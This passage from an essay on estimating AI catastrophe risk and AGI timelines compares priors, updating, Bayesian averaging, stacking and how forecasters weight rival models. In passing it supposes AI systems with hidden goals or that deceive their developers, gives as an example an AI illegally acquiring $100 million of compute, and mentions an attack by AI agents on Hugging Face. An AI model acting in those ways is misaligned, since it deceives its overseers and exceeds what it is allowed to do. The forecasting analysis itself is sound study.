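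The essay's author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens would know the mechanism, but said that people disagree about the mechanism for AI. Even a lot of data helps only if the rival models assign it different probabilities. He also argued that successful models of the present are modular, so anyone can attach either a safe or a catastrophic future to them. Unlimited computing power wouldn't supply the missing evidence, since an ideal reasoner would still have to average over every possible world that fits the data.

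Both have a point. Suppose that training either often gives AI systems hidden goals or rarely does, and that we find these equally plausible. If we put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if hidden goals are common and 5% if they are rare, the overall risk is 32.5%. If experiments then favour "rare" by 8 to 1, our estimate falls by about two-thirds, to 11%. It falls even though the experiments can't change the 5%, because among models with rare hidden goals, the safe and catastrophic ones fit the results equally well.

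Someone who puts the risk at 60% either way would learn nothing about it from those experiments. Present evidence can therefore resolve much more disagreement between people who share a view of how hidden goals lead to catastrophe than between people who don't. The commenter's ideal reasoner would also need a way to determine how hidden goals affect the risk.

In practice, rival views make different predictions about the present. For example, Yudkowsky and Christiano's views differed enough for them to bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, but the bet could provide only about 1 bit of evidence.

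### Worldviews as programming languages

The second premise is that each framework acts as its own description language. A future in which an AI deceives its developers may have a short description in one framework but a long one in another, where successful adaptation by institutions is easier to describe. The third premise is that changing the language can reverse which group of futures counts as simple. If the data can't correct the resulting priors, the risk estimate depends on the language.

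We can calculate how strong this effect would be. Suppose the high-risk models give catastrophe a probability of $p_H$, the low-risk models give it $p_L$, and the language gives the high-risk group a lead of $d$ bits. If both groups fit the past equally well, the overall risk is

$$P = \frac{2^d\,p_H + p_L}{2^d + 1}$$

The table uses 80% for $p_H$ and 5% for $p_L$.

| Lead from the language (bits) | Risk if it favours the high-risk group | Risk if it favours the low-risk group |
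|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 72% | 13% |
| 6 | 79% | 6% |

According to the essay, even a large number of moderate models may not keep the average stable, because a change of language moves whole groups of models at once. The invariance theorem limits the disagreement between two languages to the number of bits needed to translate between them. But six bits is less than one character of text, and leads of up to six bits in either direction cover almost the whole range of averages from 5% to 80%.

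The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can matter, but it doesn't show that the change matters at all. If translation adds 100 bits to every model, high-risk or low-risk, the odds between the two groups stay the same. To reverse the odds, translation would have to lengthen the models in one group much more than those in the other. The essay says this is "perhaps" true of its two frameworks, but it contains no models written out in either language to test this.

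Its two examples don't fit the argument well. Bostrom worked out the best decision for probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% and, as a footnote acknowledges, didn't defend a particular one. He and Yudkowsky may disagree about the probability, but the surgery and asteroid examples are mainly about which risks are worth taking.

Unlike a universal machine's programming language, a real worldview also makes claims about the world that can be wrong. If Yudkowsky finds it natural to expect that a powerful AI will pursue the wrong goals, he is relying on beliefs about how training works, and experiments could count against those beliefs. Calling them part of his language rules out that evidence by definition.

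The essay grants that people draw on several frameworks and that none is a formal language. It replies that the mathematics still sets a limit, because if a reasoner with infinite computing power can't escape its prior, people can't either. That follows only if the data really are screened off, which is the disputed premise.

### Opposite updates from one event

The fourth premise is that the same event can lead people with different frameworks to revise their risk estimates in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person may conclude that the risk has gone up because AI is becoming more capable faster than people can learn to control it. Another may conclude that the risk has gone down because the warning will prompt governments to act in time. If enough events have this effect, the gap between their estimates changes at random instead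 of shrinking.

Two people can update in opposite directions on the same discovery without either making a mistake. Suppose the first gives the discovery a 60% chance if AI ends in catastrophe and a 30% chance if it doesn't, while the second reverses these numbers. If both start with a 50% risk of catastrophe, the discovery moves the first to 67% and the second to 33%. Both gave the discovery a 45% chance beforehand, so it doesn't show that either was the better forecaster.

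A result in the essay's appendix weakens this premise. A change of language doesn't change the likelihood of a fully specified model, so any event moves the odds between two such models by the same factor in every language. Two people using different languages can update in opposite directions only because "catastrophe" covers many models, which their languages weight differently. Many of these models should make different predictions about events we will see soon. If one person expects governments to ignore a warning and the other expects them to respond, what governments do in the next year or two will favour one of them.

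Forecasters and their readers may still disagree about what happened. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader claimed that the public had mostly ignored or dismissed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, while governments took AI's risks seriously. The forecasters thought that AI had become much more prominent in public debate, although the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change. The reader trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression.

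The essay separately raises a problem with a common definition of an existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm such a loss by watching for a limited time, because humanity might recover later. Any program that has to classify simulated futures after a finite number of steps will therefore get some of them wrong. A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking, for example, whether more than half of humanity will die before 2100.

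### Agreeing on a test

The essay recommends that rivals look for *agreed precursors*, events that would have to come before the catastrophe and that both sides could observe. Its example for AI is a system that illegally acquires \$100 million of computing resources without human help. Both sides must also agree in advance that this event would raise the risk, or each could interpret it in their own favour.

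Models A and B could be tested in the same way, without waiting until 2031. Suppose their supporters agree that AI will do a tenth of all paid computer work a few years before AGI. A's supporters give this an 80% chance of happening by 2029, and B's give it 10%. If it happens by then, A gains 3 bits on B. If it doesn't, B gains 2.2 bits on A.

Timeline forecasters sometimes say in advance what evidence would change their forecasts. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one said that if METR's trend became very obviously superexponential, he would expect advanced AI much sooner. He committed to the direction of the change but not its size, and this helps settle a dispute only if people who forecast later dates make the same commitment.

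### Choosing, averaging or reporting a range

Until such evidence arrives, it makes sense to keep only the best model if it has a large lead. But A and B are tied, so keeping only one would mean choosing arbitrarily whether to treat AGI by 2035 as certain or impossible.

We can keep both models by averaging their probabilities, weighted by each model's posterior. With equal priors, this gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2035. We should average the probabilities rather than the dates, because the average date is 2036, which both models rule out.

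A third method, *stacking*, uses the weights that would have produced the best combined predictions in the past. A and B have made identical predictions, so every set of weights would have done equally well, and stacking can't distinguish between them.

We could also report a range. If reasonable people give A a prior of anywhere between 20% and 80%, the chance of AGI by 2035 is also between 20% and 80%. Econometricians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data narrow it down to a region but not to a point. The region can be wide, as with titotal's six curves, which reach a 10-year time horizon anywhere from mid-2026 to never. A range is enough for someone whose plan works at both ends of it, but someone who has to choose between a plan for 2031 and a plan for 2041 still needs weights.

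### Bayesian averaging when no model is true

Averaging by posterior weight has a problem even when the data favour one model. Each weight is the probability that a model is true, assuming that one of the listed models is true. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that if this assumption is false, the average eventually puts all its weight on one wrong model, the one with the lowest average logarithmic penalty.

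Suppose the true chance of a yes is 50%, but we have only two models, one that always predicts 20% and one that always predicts 70%. The 70% model is closer to the truth, so it gains an average of about 0.2 bits per outcome over the other. The table assumes equal priors and that exactly half of the outcomes are yes.

| Outcomes | Weight on the 70% model | Averaged forecast | Stacked forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
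| 0 | 50% | 45% | none yet |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 67% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9999% | 70% | 50% |

The averaged forecast gets worse as the data accumulate. After 100 outcomes, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of a model that is off by 20 percentage points. Those odds correctly compare the two models, but they don't mean that the favoured model is probably true.

Stacking looks for weights that make the combined forecast as good as possible. Let $q_{ik}$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to the $i$-th outcome after learning from all the others. With $K$ models, stacking chooses the weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that make this total as large as possible:

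$$\sum_{i} \log_2\big(w_1 q_{i1} + w_2 q_{i2} + \dots + w_K q_{iK}\big)$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Here the best weights are 0.6 for the model that forecasts 70% and 0.4 for the model that forecasts 20%, which give a combined forecast of 50%. The weights are only how much of each model to use, not the probability that it is true.

In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models are bell curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging converges on the curve centred on 3. Stacking combines several curves and predicts better than Bayesian averaging unless there are very few data points.

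The combination is still not quite right, because a mixture of curves centred on different numbers is wider than the true curve. Yoo (2018) also notes in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* that weighted sums of models can't reproduce every possible true distribution. In the yes/no example, if the true chance were 90%, stacking would put all its weight on the 70% model and still be 20 percentage points off.

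Stacking has an advantage over Bayesian averaging when a list of models contains near-copies. As Yao and colleagues added copies of the curve centred on 4, Bayesian averaging gave that curve more weight and predicted worse, while stacking hardly changed. This matters for AI timelines, where many models are variations on METR's trend. Someone who gives each of ten variations the same prior as one unrelated model gives the trend ten times as much weight as that model before looking at any data.

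Stacking is harder to use with short records. Yao and colleagues found that the scores it relies on were poor when there were fewer than five data points per parameter. By that standard, even a straight trend with three parameters needs 15 points, and the yearly series in the earlier example has only twelve. Stacking also favors models that predict data like those already seen, and these may not be the best models for forecasting ten years ahead.

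Where possible, Yao and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that includes the candidates as special cases. Forecasters can do this with exponential and superexponential growth, since a superexponential model becomes exponential when its doubling time stays constant. They would then need a prior for how quickly doubling times shorten, and with data as uninformative as METR's, that prior would still largely determine the forecast.

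### Ranking hypotheses from a language model

Weighting by simplicity and fit requires a list of hypotheses, which a language model can generate. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried this on Mini-ARC, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

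GPT-4 wrote six or twenty possible rules for each puzzle in plain English. The researchers measured the length $L$ of each rule in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and calculated

$$\text{score} = \left(1 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right) \times \text{accuracy}$$

where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest rules, and accuracy is the share of cells that the rule predicted correctly in the examples. They used the scores as weights to predict each cell of the new grid. For comparison, they also combined the same rules by Bayesian averaging, with equal priors and a likelihood based on the number of wrong cells. The table shows the share of the new grid's 25 cells that each method predicted correctly.

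| Puzzle | Rules | Simplicity and accuracy | Bayesian averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns stretch alternately up and down | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Objects move to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Columns stretch alternately up and down | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The first method got 56 of 75 cells right across the three grids, and Bayesian averaging got 53. A difference of three cells is far too small to show that either method is better.

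Barber and colleagues emphasise confidence more than accuracy. In the first puzzle, none of the six rules captured the alternating directions, so no hypothesis was true. Bayesian averaging often gave its predictions a probability of about 90%, while the simplicity method gave probabilities closer to 65%. The simplicity method did better there, as we would expect of a more cautious method when every model is wrong. But in the second puzzle, where the rules were good, Bayesian averaging gave the central cells at least 96% and the simplicity method gave them about 81%. The penalty for a correct prediction is 0.06 bits at 96% and 0.30 bits at 81%.

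The experiment also can't show that simplicity made the difference, because the methods differ in how they measure fit as well as in their priors. Multiplying by accuracy penalizes errors very lightly, since a rule that gets 90% of the cells right has only 1.125 times the weight of an equally long rule that gets 80% right. The penalty for length is also light compared with Solomonoff's prior, under which 20 extra bits would reduce a rule's weight by a factor of about a million. Barber and colleagues list separate tests of simplicity and accuracy as future work.

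### Weights on timeline models

AI timeline forecasters generally set their weights by judgement. Cotra's weights on her six estimates in Bio Anchors add up to 90%, and she left the other 10% for the possibility that none of them works. That is a simple way to allow for a missing model, although it leaves that model's predictions unspecified. Equal weights would have left the median compute requirement at about $10^{33}$ operations but raised the probability of the lowest estimate from 5% to 17%.

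Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each of five published timeline models was to be essentially accurate. On average, they gave a weight of 50% to Bio Anchors and 28% to a model by Tom Davidson that relies mainly on how long researchers have tried to build AGI without success. The combined median was 2089, compared with 2052 for Bio Anchors alone.

Staff members disagreed widely about how to weight the models. One gave Bio Anchors a weight of 83% and another gave it 42%. When applied to each model's probability of transformative AI by 2050, the first person's weights give a combined probability of about 41%, and the second's give about 26%. Epoch AI warned that the combined result depended even more on the method of averaging. For example, if one model gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%.

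AI Futures Project now combines three methods of predicting when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One method extends METR's time horizons, another extends the leading AI company's revenue, and the third extends *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Each author chose their own weights, and the group gave the most weight to uplift. The amount of uplift an Automated Coder would provide seemed clearer to them than the time horizon or revenue it would correspond to, though they acknowledged that time horizons are easier to measure.

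A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These put the Automated Coder about 21 months away. An internal survey at Anthropic found an average uplift of 4, and the group derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from such surveys. Those numbers shorten the wait to about 9 months. An uplift of 1.04 today, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, lengthens it to about 44 months with his own doubling time. The weight on each method therefore matters less than it seems, because changing the inputs to a single method can move the date by years.

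The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods and the methods share the same projection of effective compute. An error in that projection would affect every date. The authors said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but might still have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift estimates.

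The authors also disagree with one another. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task hadn't moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's was less than two and a half years away, and asked which milestones would resolve the difference. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning but didn't name any milestones.
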